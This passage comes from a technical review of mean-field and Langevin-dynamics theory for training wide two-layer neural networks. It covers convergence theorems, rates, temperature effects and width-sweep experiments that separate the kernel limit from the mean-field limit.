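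The limit is then a global minimum of the loss. The theorem also requires a smooth convex loss and smooth neuron outputs. A second version covers neurons that are homogeneous only in the output weight, such as sigmoid neurons, but its condition on the initial density is more technical.

The proof in the review by Bach and Chizat follows each neuron's length R = |θ| and direction θ/R separately. By homogeneity, Ψ(θ) = R² Ψ(θ/R), so the length changes at the rate

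dR/dt = −2R Ψ(θ/R).

If each neuron is weighted by R², its weight grows at the relative rate −4Ψ(θ/R). Suppose training converges to a density that is not a global minimum. At that density, the potential is zero in every occupied direction but negative in some others. Choose a level v < 0 that the potential crosses with a nonzero slope, and let A be the set of directions where the potential is below v.

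Late in training, the potential throughout A is less than v/2, and neurons on the edge of A move inwards. A also contains some mass at that time, because a smooth flow can stretch the initial density but cannot leave a gap in it. The total weight in A therefore keeps growing at a relative rate of at least 2|v|, which contradicts the assumption that training converges.

The argument does not show that training converges. It also gives no estimate of the time required, since the initial mass in A may be tiny. And it applies to infinitely many neurons, whereas a finite network covers only m directions, perhaps none of them in A. Chizat and Bach call their result a first consistency principle, and study an ideal process that real training can only approximate.

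Experiments suggest that moderate widths are often enough to reach the best fit. Bach and Chizat trained ReLU networks to reproduce a fixed teacher network with four neurons and two input variables. At widths of 100 and 1,000, all the trained neurons converged to the teacher's neurons. A network of five neurons could have fitted the teacher exactly, but training did not always reach that fit. A width of 20 was enough in the run they show, and they pose why as an open question.

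They then repeated the test with 100 input variables and a teacher of ten neurons, training 30 networks at each width. They counted a run as successful if the final squared error was below 0.001. The success rate rose quickly towards 100% as the width increased beyond ten. A few neurons can represent these targets exactly, so the experiment does not show how wide a network must be for a more complicated target.

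### The version for ReLU networks

The 2018 theorem does not cover the ReLU because of its corner at zero. *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent Training for Two-Layer ReLU-Networks* (Wojtowytsch, 2020) deals with the corner by restricting the initial weights and the data.

The restriction on the weights comes from a conserved quantity, |w|² − a², where w includes the bias. Multiplying the equation for da/dt by a and the equation for dw/dt by w shows that this quantity stays constant during training. If |a| ≤ |w| at the start, the input weights w can reach zero only if the output weight a does too. This matters because the set of inputs that activate a neuron changes abruptly when w passes through zero. A suitable initialization draws a uniformly from [−1, 1] and w uniformly from the unit sphere.

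The inputs must also be spread out smoothly, so that turning a neuron slightly switches its response on or off for only a small share of them. This excludes a finite training set, where the response to an example can switch abruptly. The theorem therefore concerns the loss over a population of inputs. The loss must be convex with a bounded slope, but the squared loss is also allowed when the data are bounded.

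Wojtowytsch places a condition on the potential Ψ rather than assuming that the density converges. This condition is weaker because many different densities compute the same function, and training could drift among them. The potential always has at least one limit along some sequence of times. Wojtowytsch proves that the loss approaches the lowest value any predictor can achieve if and only if there is only one such limit, which is then zero. This holds even if no density attains the lowest loss.

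The proof compares two growth rates. Let N be the average of |θ|² over the neurons. The loss falls at a rate equal to the neurons' mean squared speed, so moving far uses up loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

N(t) ≤ 2N(0) + 2L(0) t.

If the potential converged to a nonzero limit, neurons in directions where it is negative would make N grow exponentially and eventually violate the bound. So if the potential has a unique limit, that limit must be zero.

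The argument, like the proof of Bach and Chizat, assumes that the limiting potential has levels at which its slope is nonzero. This has not been verified in general. Smooth potentials have such levels by the Morse–Sard theorem, but potentials of ReLU networks are less smooth. Wojtowytsch proves the property for two input variables and gives evidence that it may fail for eight or more. Without this assumption, a weaker theorem still holds, which states that the loss approaches its lowest value if and only if the potential approaches zero.

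### Other activations

*On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (Petit, Poon and Peyré, 2026) extends the argument to activations that are not exactly homogeneous. These include the sigmoid, tanh, and the GELU and SiLU, which are smooth variants of the ReLU that resemble it only for large inputs. The paper also allows Gaussian initial weights, whereas the 2018 theorem required some or all of the initial weights to lie in a bounded region.

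Their central idea is an "escape region", which serves as A. It is a set of parameter values from which neurons keep moving to lower the loss, even if the density differs slightly from its supposed limit. An initial density with mass everywhere puts some neurons in this region, and their mean squared size then grows without bound. This contradicts convergence in the Wasserstein distance, so a density with an escape region cannot be the limit. Most of the work is constructing such a region for each type of activation.

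Networks with several outputs are harder to analyse because each neuron has a vector of output weights, which can turn away from the directions that lower the loss while the input weights are still moving. Petit and colleagues control this turning either by assuming an extra non-degeneracy condition or by using the activation's behaviour at large weights. The same method applies to a single attention layer, a component of language models, where the number of attention heads replaces the width.

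The theorem still assumes that the density converges, and it gives no convergence rate. It also does not cover penalties on the weights, which the 2018 theorem allowed.

### A failure predicted from the equation

Mei and colleagues used the mean-field equation to construct a case in which training fails. They reused the two Gaussians with the same mean, now with Δ = 0.5 and 320 input variables. As before, each neuron computes σ(w·x) and has no output weight. The new activation is not monotone. It equals −2.5 below zero, falls linearly to −4 at 0.5, rises to 7.5 at 1.5 and stays there.

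One experiment used 800 neurons and two Gaussian starting distributions, with typical weight lengths of 0.1 and 0.4. One run ended with a small loss and the other with a large one. The one-dimensional equation for the weight lengths predicted both outcomes and tracked the loss and the average length during training.

The formula for dR/dt given earlier for this problem explains the difference. With infinitely many input variables, dR/dt is about −3.7 for neurons of length 0.1 and about +6.1 for neurons of length 0.4. The shorter neurons respond mostly to the falling part of the activation, so they shrink towards zero. At length zero, the network outputs −2.5 for both classes and has a loss of 3.6, compared with 0.5 for a network that always outputs zero.

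At this density, the potential is 6.25 at length zero and about 2.2 at length 1, so moving some mass directly from zero to 1 would lower the loss. But neurons at length zero stay there, because it is a local minimum of the potential.

A Gaussian start has some mass at every length and in every direction, so a lack of initial mass does not explain the failure. Chizat and Bach's theorem does not apply because the neurons have no output weight and the activation is not homogeneous. Homogeneity lets a small share of neurons grow until they dominate the output, but here each neuron contributes at most 7.5/m, so the few that start at a useful length cannot gain influence.

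For monotone activations such as the one in the earlier simulation, Mei and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent comes within any chosen margin of the lowest loss on this problem, provided there are enough input variables and the width is at least proportional to their number. The time this takes depends on the margin but not on the width. The proof assumes that the initial density of lengths is bounded and gives a lower loss than a network that always outputs zero. In practice, training can succeed without meeting both conditions, as in the earlier simulation with Δ = 0.8, which went well although its initial loss was about 0.8, above the proof's limit of 0.5.

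### How fast the loss falls

Mei and colleagues show that convergence is exponential when all the neurons start close to a single stationary point at which the potential curves upwards in every direction. Most targets need neurons in many different places, and the speed of convergence then depends on how smooth the target is.

The bound on N also limits how fast training can fit rough targets. The squares of the weights grow at most in proportion to time, and a network with such weights can approximate a general target only slowly when there are many input variables. According to Wojtowytsch, the squared loss for general targets therefore cannot fall faster than t^(−4/(d−2)), where d is the number of input variables. At that rate, a tenfold reduction in the loss takes 100 times as long with 10 input variables and 10²⁵ times as long with 102.

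Chizat and colleagues prove a much faster rate for smooth targets. They consider an infinitely wide ReLU network that trains both layers, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere. They describe the network by a density over the directions of the input weights. During training this density moves, and it also grows or shrinks as neurons change size. If the target comes from a density with k derivatives, the loss falls at least as fast as

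t^(−(1 + 2k/d)),

where d is the number of input variables. The theorem requires k to be at least d/2 + 1, so the exponent is at least 2 + 2/d. For d = 10 and k = 6 the loss falls like t^(−2.2), and for k = 25 like t^(−6).

Smoothness helps because a smooth target contains little fine detail, and fine detail in the density is slow to correct. Such detail has little effect on the output, so the forces that correct it are weak. A ripple in the density with twice as many waves takes roughly 2^d times as long to correct, or about 1,000 times as long for d = 10.

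To turn this into a proof, Chizat and colleagues show that the slope of the loss cannot become too small while the loss is still large. They derive an inequality of the form

dL/dt ≤ −c L^b, with b > 1,

which makes the loss fall at least as fast as t^(−1/(b−1)). The inequality does not hold for every density. It requires a density that stays positive in every direction and does not develop too much fine detail. Most of the proof shows that a flow starting close enough to the target keeps these two properties.

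The assumptions are therefore strong:

- The initial loss must be below some small threshold, which the theorem does not give as a number.
- The initial and target densities must be smooth and positive in every direction.
- The target must take the same value at x and −x, and the output weights cannot be negative. A smooth even function then has to be shifted upwards by a constant before the network can represent it.
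- The number of input variables must be even, though Chizat and colleagues regard this as a convenience of the proof.

In tests of the theorem with 800 student neurons, 800 teacher neurons and two input variables, every run converged, including runs from starts that the theorem does not cover. The measured rates were slightly faster than predicted. The paper concludes that counterexamples may be hard to find. But finite ReLU networks are known to have local minima that are not global, so a close start may be needed for convergence itself and not only for the proof.

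A related problem shows why a rate for all starting points is difficult. If the target comes from a density ρ*, the loss is

L = ½ ∫∫ U(θ, θ′) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ) (ρ − ρ*)(dθ′),

which statisticians call a squared maximum mean discrepancy, apart from the factor ½. *Wasserstein gradient flows of Maximum Mean Discrepancy with energy kernels* (2026) studies such losses with U replaced by a function of the distance between two points, and proves that no single rate can hold for all starts. A density that begins very far from the target stays near its starting place for an arbitrarily long time. The interaction in a neural network has a different form, so this does not rule out a global rate there.

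Petit and colleagues' global theorem and Chizat and colleagues' local rate both concern infinitely wide networks. Glasgow and Bruna cite them and ask when such guarantees also hold at finite width. Their bound requires the loss to fall faster than t⁻², and the smoothness that Chizat and colleagues require is just enough for this. The rate and the bound do not yet combine into one guarantee, because the bound assumes an activation smoother than the ReLU.

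### The easier guarantee of the kernel limit

In the kernel limit the residual obeys a linear equation, so with a positive definite kernel, training fits all M targets and no one has to assume convergence. The mean-field residual obeys almost the same equation, and on M training examples the loss changes at the rate

dL/dt = −rᵀKr/M²,

where r is the vector of residuals and K the current kernel matrix. The difference is that K now depends on the moving density. Training can stall with an error remaining only if K becomes singular.

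This happened in the example with all the neurons at (1, 1). The kernel is 2 for the input 1 and 0 for the input −1, so the error at −1 has no effect on training. In the kernel limit, a spread-out initial density prevents this failure throughout training because the density does not change. In the mean-field limit the density does change, so a proof has to show that the neurons never reach an arrangement that leaves an error uncorrected.

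This is easier to check when the training inputs are linearly independent. Petit and colleagues cite a proof by Chen and others that, for such inputs, the training loss falls exponentially under mean-field scaling if the output weights are fixed. The input-weight part of the kernel is ⟨a² σ′(w·x) σ′(w·x′)⟩ x·x′, where the average is over the current density. For linearly independent inputs, the matrix of values x·x′ is positive definite and does not change during training. The smallest eigenvalue of this part of the kernel is at least the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix times the smallest value of ⟨a² σ′(w·x)²⟩ over the examples. So the kernel stays positive definite as long as, for each example x, some neurons have both a and σ′(w·x) nonzero. But the inputs can be linearly independent only if there are no more examples than input variables.

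## Adding noise to give training a temperature and an equilibrium

Training without noise can stall at a poor fit because no force moves neurons into the empty regions where they would help. Adding random noise to every neuron's motion sends some neurons into every region, and for bounded, smooth neurons one can then prove convergence instead of assuming it. Training with noise minimizes a free energy instead of the loss, and at low temperature the proven upper bound on the time to reach that minimum can be exponentially long.

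### Random kicks and weight decay

With the 1/m output factor, one step of noisy gradient descent is

θᵢ ← θᵢ + ε (E[r ∇φ(x; θᵢ)] − λθᵢ) + √(2ετ) zᵢ.

The step size ε corresponds to a learning rate of mε on the loss. The term −λθᵢ is weight decay, which pulls the parameters towards zero. The vector zᵢ contains standard Gaussian numbers, drawn anew for each neuron at each step. The temperature is τ.

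The kicks scale with √ε because the typical size of a sum of independent kicks grows as the square root of their number. Over a time t, which contains t/ε steps, they move each parameter by about √(2τt), whatever the step size. With τ = 0.01 and ε = 0.001, one kick is about 0.0045, and the 1,000 kicks in one unit of time add up to about 0.14. Weight decay keeps the kicks from spreading the neurons without limit. Without data, the two effects would balance once each parameter had variance τ/λ.

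To see what the kicks do to the density, take a smooth function χ as before. A kick has mean zero, so its first-order effect on the average of χ vanishes. Its second-order effect is ετΔχ, where the Laplacian Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Integration by parts moves these derivatives onto the density, which gives

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇Ψ_λ) + τΔρ, with Ψ_λ(θ; ρ) = Ψ(θ; ρ) + (λ/2)|θ|².

Mei and colleagues derived this equation in 2018 for training with one fresh example per step. Each neuron moves at random, but the density evolves deterministically because the noise is independent across neurons and averages out over the population. This limit is called mean-field Langevin dynamics.

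### Free energy and equilibrium

The quantity that now falls during training is the free energy

F(ρ) = L(ρ) + (λ/2) ∫ |θ|² ρ(dθ) − τS(ρ), with S(ρ) = −∫ ρ log ρ dθ.

S is the entropy, which is large when the density is spread out and −∞ when it consists of isolated points. Since τΔρ = ∇·(ρ ∇(τ log ρ)), the density equation becomes

∂ρ/∂t = ∇·(ρ ∇(Ψ_λ + τ log ρ)).

Mass flows down the potential and also away from crowded regions. This is again a Wasserstein gradient flow, and along it

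dF/dt = −∫ |∇(Ψ_λ + τ log ρ)|² ρ(dθ).

The loss on its own may rise, for instance when the neurons start out crowded together.

The free energy stops falling when Ψ_λ + τ log ρ has no slope wherever there is mass. With noise there is mass everywhere, so the sum must be constant over the whole parameter space. The equilibrium is therefore

ρ*(θ) = exp(−Ψ_λ(θ; ρ*)/τ)/Z,

where the number Z makes the total mass 1. Physicists call this a Gibbs distribution. Usually the energy in such a formula is known in advance, but here it contains the residual, which depends on ρ*. The density has to reproduce the energy that produces it, so the formula is a self-consistency equation. With M training examples, it amounts to M equations for the M residuals.

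The network with φ = aw, one input x = 1 and the target 1 shows how this works. For a given residual r, the potential is −r aw + (λ/2)(a² + w²), so the Gibbs distribution is Gaussian. Its average of aw is τr/(λ² − r²), and self-consistency requires

r = 1 − τr/(λ² − r²).

For λ = 0.1 and τ = 0.01, the solution is r ≈ 0.095, so the network outputs about 0.905. The neurons' standard deviation is about 1.4 along the line a = w and about 0.23 across it. As the temperature goes to zero, the output tends to 0.9, which is still below the target because of weight decay.

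There is only one equilibrium, because the loss is convex along mixtures of densities and the term −τS is strictly convex. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, by contrast, the average spin s satisfies s = tanh(s/τ) in suitable units. Above τ = 1 the only solution is zero, but at τ = 0.5 there are also solutions at about 0.96 and −0.96, so the magnet can settle in either of two states. The network and the magnet differ because their pair energies have opposite signs.

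Training most closely resembles thermodynamics when noise is added, since it then has a temperature, an entropy and a free energy that never increases. If the steps are small, even a network of finite width has an exact equilibrium, in which the probability of a set of m neurons is proportional to exp(−H_λ/τ). Here H_λ is the total energy H = mL plus the weight penalty (λ/2) Σᵢ |θᵢ|².

### Why minibatch noise is different

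Ordinary training on random minibatches is also noisy, but its noise does not produce this equilibrium. All the neurons respond to the same examples, so their random movements are correlated. This noise vanishes as the steps get smaller, as in the derivation of the mean-field equation. It also has the residual as a factor, so it disappears once the network fits every example, while the added noise continues.

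According to Huang and Deng, training with minibatch noise can settle into a steady state that is not an equilibrium. The distribution of the parameters stops changing, but the parameters keep circulating through it, which cannot happen in thermal equilibrium. With constant noise of equal strength in every direction, the time to escape from a local minimum grows exponentially with the height of the loss barrier divided by the temperature. Huang and Deng cite a calculation for minibatch noise and the squared loss in which the escape time depends instead on the difference in the logarithm of the loss, and the escape rate is a power law in the learning rate. The theorems on mean-field Langevin dynamics therefore describe a different algorithm from ordinary minibatch training.

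### Exponential convergence

Mei and colleagues proved convergence to the minimum of the free energy in 2018, but without a general rate. Later proofs of a rate needed strong noise or regularization, or more complicated mathematics. In 2022, Nitanda, Wu and Suzuki, in *Convex Analysis of the Mean Field Langevin Dynamics*, and Chizat, in *Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics*, independently found the same short proof of an exponential rate at any positive temperature.

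The proof compares the current density ρ with the Gibbs distribution for the current residual,

ν(θ) ∝ exp(−Ψ_λ(θ; ρ)/τ).

This is where the neurons would settle if the residual stopped changing, and Nitanda and colleagues call it the proximal Gibbs distribution. Two quantities measure how far ρ is from ν:

- the relative entropy KL(ρ|ν) = ∫ ρ log(ρ/ν) dθ, which is zero only if the densities are equal;
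- the relative Fisher information I(ρ|ν) = ∫ |∇ log(ρ/ν)|² ρ dθ, which measures how steeply their ratio varies.

The distribution ν satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality with constant c > 0 if, for every density ρ,

KL(ρ|ν) ≤ I(ρ|ν)/(2c).

The inequality means that if a density ρ is far from ν, the ratio ρ/ν must vary steeply in some region with enough mass. The gradient τ∇ log(ρ/ν) equals ∇(Ψ_λ + τ log ρ), which drives training, so a density far from ν cannot be nearly stationary.

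The proof has three steps. First, the free energy falls at the rate τ² I(ρ|ν). Second, the log-Sobolev inequality makes this rate at least 2cτ² KL(ρ|ν). Third, because the loss is convex in the density,

F(ρ) − F(ρ*) ≤ τ KL(ρ|ν).

Together they show that the excess free energy falls at a relative rate of at least 2cτ, so

F(ρ(t)) − F(ρ*) ≤ e^(−2cτt) [F(ρ(0)) − F(ρ*)].

The constant c has to hold for every ν that can occur during training. Chizat obtains one when the neuron outputs are smooth and at most B in size, and the average target for each input is at most Y. Weight decay alone gives a Gaussian, whose constant is λ/τ. The data add a term to the potential that is at most B(B + Y) in size, and a standard perturbation result limits the damage this can do:

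c ≥ (λ/τ) e^(−2B(B+Y)/τ).

Neurons of the form a σ(w·x) do not satisfy the bound B, since a can be arbitrarily large. In the φ = aw example with λ = 0.1, the residual starts near 1, so exp(−Ψ_λ/τ) grows without limit along the line a = w, and no proximal Gibbs distribution exists at the start of training. The proof therefore does not apply, although this network still reaches its equilibrium.

Nitanda and colleagues also cover finite steps, which leave an error proportional to ε. For a finite training set, they show that τ KL(ρ|ν) is exactly the duality gap, the difference between the free energy and a lower bound that depends on only M numbers. One can therefore estimate how far training is from the minimum without knowing the minimum. They estimated the gap for 1,000 tanh neurons trained on 1,000 examples, with τ = 0.01, and it became small towards the end of training.

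### Width errors that stop growing

In the coupling argument for noiseless networks, the difference between a finite network and its limit could grow like e^(Ct). Noise adds a pull towards equilibrium that limits this growth. Let D be the excess free energy per neuron of a network of width m. Roughly, D obeys

dD/dt ≤ −2cτD + b/m,

where b/m is the effect of having only m neurons. It follows that

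D(t) ≤ e^(−2cτt) D(0) + b/(2cτm).

The first term decays, and the second does not depend on time.

The proofs need more care than this. The finite-width error bound in Nitanda and colleagues' paper still grows exponentially with time. Chen, Ren and Wang (2022), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for mean field Langevin dynamics*, proved a bound that holds for all times, both in Wasserstein distance and in relative entropy. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform-in-time propagation of chaos for kinetic mean field Langevin dynamics*, did the same for training with momentum.

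Huang and Deng give the general form of such results. The relative entropy between the joint distribution of the m neurons and that of m independent draws from ρ*, divided by m, is at most of order e^(−2cτt) + 1/m. Late in training, the joint distribution of any three neurons therefore differs from that of three independent draws by a relative entropy of order 3/m at most, so propagation of chaos holds without a time limit.

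The rough inequality also shows that when c is tiny, convergence is slow and the error b/(2cτm) may be large unless the network is very wide. Glasgow and Bruna, whose own bound holds for all times without noise, observe that the log-Sobolev assumption often replaces an exponentially large width with an exponentially long running time.

### The cost of a low temperature

A potential with two wells shows why c can be exponentially small. Suppose each neuron has one parameter θ and the potential is fixed at h(θ² − 1)², which has wells at −1 and 1 and a barrier of height h between them. At low temperature, ν has half of its mass in each well, and its density at the top of the barrier is e^(−h/τ) times its density at the bottom of either well.

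Now let ρ have almost all its mass in the left well, with the same shape as ν there. The ratio ρ/ν is 2 on the left and 0 on the right, so KL(ρ|ν) is about log 2. The ratio varies only near the barrier, where there is almost no mass, so I(ρ|ν) is of order e^(−h/τ). By the log-Sobolev inequality, c is then at most of this order, ignoring powers of τ. The neurons on the left have already settled in their well, and only a rare run of kicks in the same direction carries one over the barrier.

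The next table gives the time needed to reduce the excess free energy by a factor of 100. The second column uses Chizat's bound with B = Y = 1 and λ = 0.1. The third uses Kramers' estimate of the barrier-crossing rate with h = 1.

| Temperature τ | Guaranteed time for bounded neurons | Estimated time for two fixed wells |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10¹⁰ | 190 |
| 0.1 | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 28,000 |
| 0.05 | 10³⁶ | 6 × 10⁸ |

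The guaranteed times are much longer because the bound uses the largest possible variation of the data term instead of the height of an actual barrier. But the two-well time is also exponential in 1/τ, so no general argument can remove this dependence.

In a network, the wells can change during training, because too many neurons in one well change the residual, which can tilt the potential or remove the barrier. Training may therefore be much faster than the guaranteed rate. Nitanda and colleagues ran an experiment at temperature 0.01, where the bound with B = Y = 1 contains a factor of e^(−400), and the duality gap still closed. Chizat acknowledges that his proof relies on the noise and does not use the structure that often lets noiseless training converge.

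Choosing a high temperature does not solve the problem, because the entropy term then moves the equilibrium away from the best fit. Chizat instead studies lowering the temperature gradually, which is known as annealing. If the temperature falls like A/log t, with A large enough, the loss plus weight penalty approaches its lowest possible value, and the remaining gap is at most of order (log log t)/log t. For B = Y = 1 the theorem requires A > 4, so the temperature reaches 0.1 only after a time of more than e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. Faster cooling can fail when the potential is fixed.

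In Chizat's experiment, τ decreased much faster, in proportion to one over the number of steps. The task was to match 50 moving particles to ten fixed points in a two-dimensional periodic space. Averaged over ten runs, annealing gave a better match than noiseless descent, which got stuck in poorer local minima. The problem has the same mathematical form as training a two-layer network but is far smaller.

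Noisy training can need very little data even when its guaranteed running time is exponential. In the sparse parity problem, for example, the target is the product of k out of d input signs. *Mean-field Analysis on Two-layer Neural Networks from a Kernel Perspective* (Takakura and Suzuki, 2024) cites a result that mean-field Langevin dynamics learns this target from a number of examples proportional to d, but in exponential time. Kernel methods need on the order of dᵏ examples.

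### Output weights that adjust instantly

Earlier proofs kept the output weights fixed or clipped the neuron outputs. Takakura and Suzuki handle unbounded output weights by training them much faster than the input weights, so that they are always at their best values for the current hidden neurons. A penalty p on the squared output weights makes these values unique and bounded.

What remains is to choose the density μ of the input weights. This density determines the kernel

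k(x, x′; μ) = ∫ σ(w·x) σ(w·x′) μ(dw),

which is the output-weight part of the neural tangent kernel. Training the hidden neurons thus amounts to selecting a kernel for the data.

The network's output is no longer linear in the density, since the best output weights also depend on μ, so convexity is not obvious. For the squared loss on M examples, one can check it directly. With the best output weights, the loss plus their penalty equals

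(p/2) yᵀ(K + MpI)⁻¹y,

where K is the matrix of kernel values and I the identity matrix. This expression is convex in K, and K is linear in μ. Takakura and Suzuki prove convexity for general convex losses.

The rest of the argument then goes through for smooth, bounded activations such as tanh. The excess free energy falls exponentially, and for m neurons and step size ε the remaining error is of order 1/m + ε at all times. For the squared loss with targets of size at most Y, the log-Sobolev constant is

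c = (λ/τ) e^(−2Y²/(pτ)),

where λ is now the penalty on the input weights. With Y = 1 and p = τ = 0.1, the exponential factor is e^(−200), so the low-temperature problem remains.

They also show that the kernel adapts to the data. For a target that depends on one hidden direction, the alignment between kernel and target is at most of order 1/√d at the start and reaches order one during training.

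### A bound from the second law

The paper *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* avoids the log-Sobolev inequality. It studies noisy gradient flow on the squared loss for networks of finite width and any fixed depth. It defines the temperature T relative to the loss L, not the total energy mL.

The version of the second law used here says that the relative entropy between the current distribution of the weights and their equilibrium never increases. The paper chooses the weight decay so that, without data, the initial Gaussian distribution p₀ would already be the equilibrium. With data, the equilibrium is p₀ multiplied by e^(−L/T) and normalized. Since the weights start at p₀, the second law limits how far their distribution can ever move from it. For any non-negative function g of the weights and any q > 1, the average of g at time t satisfies

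E_t[g] ≤ (E₀[e^(2(q−1)L/T)])^(1/(2q)) (E₀[g^(q/(q−1))])^((q−1)/q),

where E₀ is the average over the initial weights.

This inequality bounds the probability of an event during training using its probability at the start. At low temperature T, q − 1 has to be about T to keep the first factor of order one. An event with initial probability P then has probability at most about P^T later in training. For T = 0.01, an initial probability of 10⁻³⁰⁰ gives a bound of 10⁻³.

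Training cannot make progress when the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel matrix is too small. The probability of this at initialization falls exponentially with the width, so in a wide enough network the eigenvalue stays large enough throughout training, even if the weights move far from where they started. The expected training loss then falls exponentially to a positive floor, at a rate that does not depend on the temperature.

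The loss has a floor because the noise never stops. In the standard parameterization with one hidden layer and M examples, a floor of δ requires a temperature T of at most order δ/M and a width of at least order M/T, ignoring logarithms. For M = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, this means a temperature of 10⁻⁴ and a width of 10⁷, apart from constants. With more hidden layers, or in the NTK parameterization, the temperature must be of order δ/M², which raises the width in this example to 10¹⁰. For one hidden layer, switching off the noise at a suitable time lets the loss go to zero with positive probability, under further conditions on the width and temperature.

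The theorem requires a smooth activation that is zero at zero and bounded in the last hidden layer. The inputs must have equal length and be sufficiently distinct, but the targets can be any bounded numbers, including random ones. The temperature has to be so low because the theorem allows random targets. An earlier theorem shows that if T is much larger than 1/M, the training and test losses are nearly equal. A network cannot predict random labels on new data, so at such a temperature it cannot fit them in training either.

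The result does not extend to the mean-field scaling. With an output factor of 1/m and weights of order one, weight decay keeps the floor high unless T is at most of order 1/(Mm), while controlling the kernel requires T to be at least of order M/m. No temperature satisfies both conditions when M is large. The authors suggest that this is because their method preserves good properties of the initial weights, whereas mean-field training is expected to succeed by creating new features that depend on the targets.

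In their experiments with one hidden layer in the standard parameterization, the gradients of the output with respect to the weights changed substantially under noise, so training did not look lazy. The theorem does not require lazy training or rule it out.

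## Testing which limit a trained network follows, and what difference it makes

Finding out which limit a scaling rule leads to requires training networks at several widths, because a limit describes what happens as the width grows. If the neurons move less and less as the network widens, the rule leads to the kernel limit, and if they keep moving the same distance, it leads to the mean-field limit. Which limit predicts better depends on the data and the architecture. The largest known differences between the limits are for targets that depend on a few hidden directions.

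### A sweep over three widths

Choose a width m, such as 256, and train networks of width m, 4m and 16m on the same examples, with several random seeds each. The output factor, the initial weights and the learning rate must follow one scaling rule. For weights of order one, this means a learning rate proportional to m^(2γ−1) and the same number of steps at every width. Four measurements are useful:

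- the relative movement of the neurons, √(Σᵢ|θᵢ(T) − θᵢ(0)|² / Σᵢ|θᵢ(0)|²), where T is the end of training;
- the relative change in the neural tangent kernel, ‖K(T) − K(0)‖/‖K(0)‖, where K is the matrix of kernel values on a fixed set of test inputs and ‖K‖² is the sum of its squared entries;
- the root mean square of the initial output on those test inputs;
- the loss after each step.

Power counting predicts how the first three change each time the width quadruples.

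| Multiplied by, when m becomes 4m | γ = 1/2 | γ = 3/4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron movement | 0.5 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Kernel change | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Initial output | 1 | 0.71 | 0.5 |

The kernel row assumes one hidden layer and symmetric output weights, which cancel the first-order change in the kernel. In deeper networks, Geiger and colleagues measured a change that would only halve at γ = 1/2.

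For each γ in the table, the loss curves at different widths should approach a common curve, since each of these rules has a limit. Their agreement shows that the widths are large enough, but we need the movement or the kernel to identify the limit.

The earlier network with φ = aw and one training example illustrates a clear result. With a target of 2 and widths of 100, 400 and 1,600, at γ = 1/2, a + w grows by 10.4%, 5.1% and 2.5% respectively, and the kernel by 2.0%, 0.5% and 0.12%. At γ = 1, a + w grows by 106% and the kernel by 124% at all three widths. These figures ignore the randomness of the initial weights.

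The same sweep works when γ is unknown. If the movement is M₁ at width m and M₁₆ at width 16m, then log(M₁/M₁₆)/log 16 estimates the exponent s in Yang and Hu's classification. Each layer's movement should be measured relative to that layer's initial size, because the same function can be written with smaller output weights.

### How the measurements mislead

Short training makes a mean-field network look lazy. If we stop the γ = 1 network above when its output reaches 0.2 instead of 2, a + w has grown by 10.4% and the kernel by 2.0%. A small target has the same effect, since training towards 0.2 ends at the same point. The γ = 1/2 network of width 100 gives exactly the same values, so one run cannot distinguish the two rules. To tell them apart, we can train networks of several widths, since only the γ = 1/2 values fall as the width grows.

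Large targets cause the opposite mistake by hiding the kernel limit. With a target of 100 and γ = 1/2, a + w grows by 348%, 218% and 128% at the three widths. This growth is large and does not yet halve from one width to the next, although γ = 1/2 leads to the kernel limit. With the cross-entropy loss, very long training can also hide that limit, because the kernel of any finite network eventually changes. It helps to compare the networks at a fixed training loss as well as at a fixed time.

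At γ = 1, if the learning rate does not grow with m, quadrupling the width cuts neuron movement after a fixed number of steps to a quarter, so training looks even lazier than in the kernel limit. The error is visible in the loss curves, which flatten as the network widens. A learning rate that is too large for wide networks is easier to notice than one that is too small. In *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023), Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues trained transformers in the standard parameterization with one learning rate for all widths, and the widest ones failed to learn.

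Outputs have to be squared before they are averaged over seeds. At γ = 1/2 the initial output is a random function with mean zero, so averaging the outputs of 16 networks shrinks its typical size to a quarter. At γ = 1 the initial output of a single network shrinks by the same factor when the width grows from m to 16m. Each trained network's kernel has to be compared with that network's own initial kernel, because the initial kernels of two seeds differ by about 1/√m, and this difference halves each time the width quadruples, whether or not the neurons move.

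Some studies reduce the kernel to one number. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (2025) uses the trace ratio, the change in the kernel's trace up to the point of lowest test loss, divided by the initial trace. This makes networks of different sizes comparable, but a kernel can change while its trace stays the same. For example, if its eigenvalues along two fixed directions go from 1.5 and 0.5 to 0.5 and 1.5, the trace ratio is zero, while the relative change defined above is 0.89. The paper also predicts that the trace stops changing at infinite width, which is true under the kernel scaling but not the mean-field scaling.

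### Raising γ on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Yu and Spiliopoulos trained networks with one hidden layer of 100, 500, 1,000 or 3,000 neurons on the MNIST digits, varying γ from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1. The learning rate was m^(2γ−2) per step, as in their theorem. Accuracy on the 10,000 test images rose with γ at every width, for both the cross-entropy and the squared loss. The differences in accuracy between values of γ were larger for wider networks.

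A further experiment on CIFAR-10 used a network with eight convolutional layers of 64 channels each, followed by a fully connected layer. Accuracy again rose with γ, but here the gaps did not change much with width.

Power counting fits the widening gaps on MNIST. Ignoring constants, neurons at γ = 0.5 move by 0.1 in a network of 100 neurons and by 0.018 in a network of 3,000, while at γ = 1 they move by 1 at both widths. At γ = 0.9, neurons in a network of 3,000 still move by 0.45, so these networks are far from the kernel limit that the theorem predicts at this γ.

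However, the experiment compares accuracies and does not isolate the effect of neuron movement, because raising γ also shrinks the network's random initial output. Part of that output remains after training and adds error. With 3,000 neurons, the initial output falls from order 1 at γ = 0.5 to about 0.2 at γ = 0.7.

Training time is another possible explanation. With these learning rates, the output changes at a rate of order 1/m per step for every γ, so in one pass through the data a network of 3,000 neurons trains for a thirtieth of the rescaled time that a network of 100 does. Accuracy on the training images also rose with γ, so the networks with a small γ may have been further from convergence. Pairing the neurons and stopping at a fixed training loss would remove both complications.

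### The output scale at which behaviour changes

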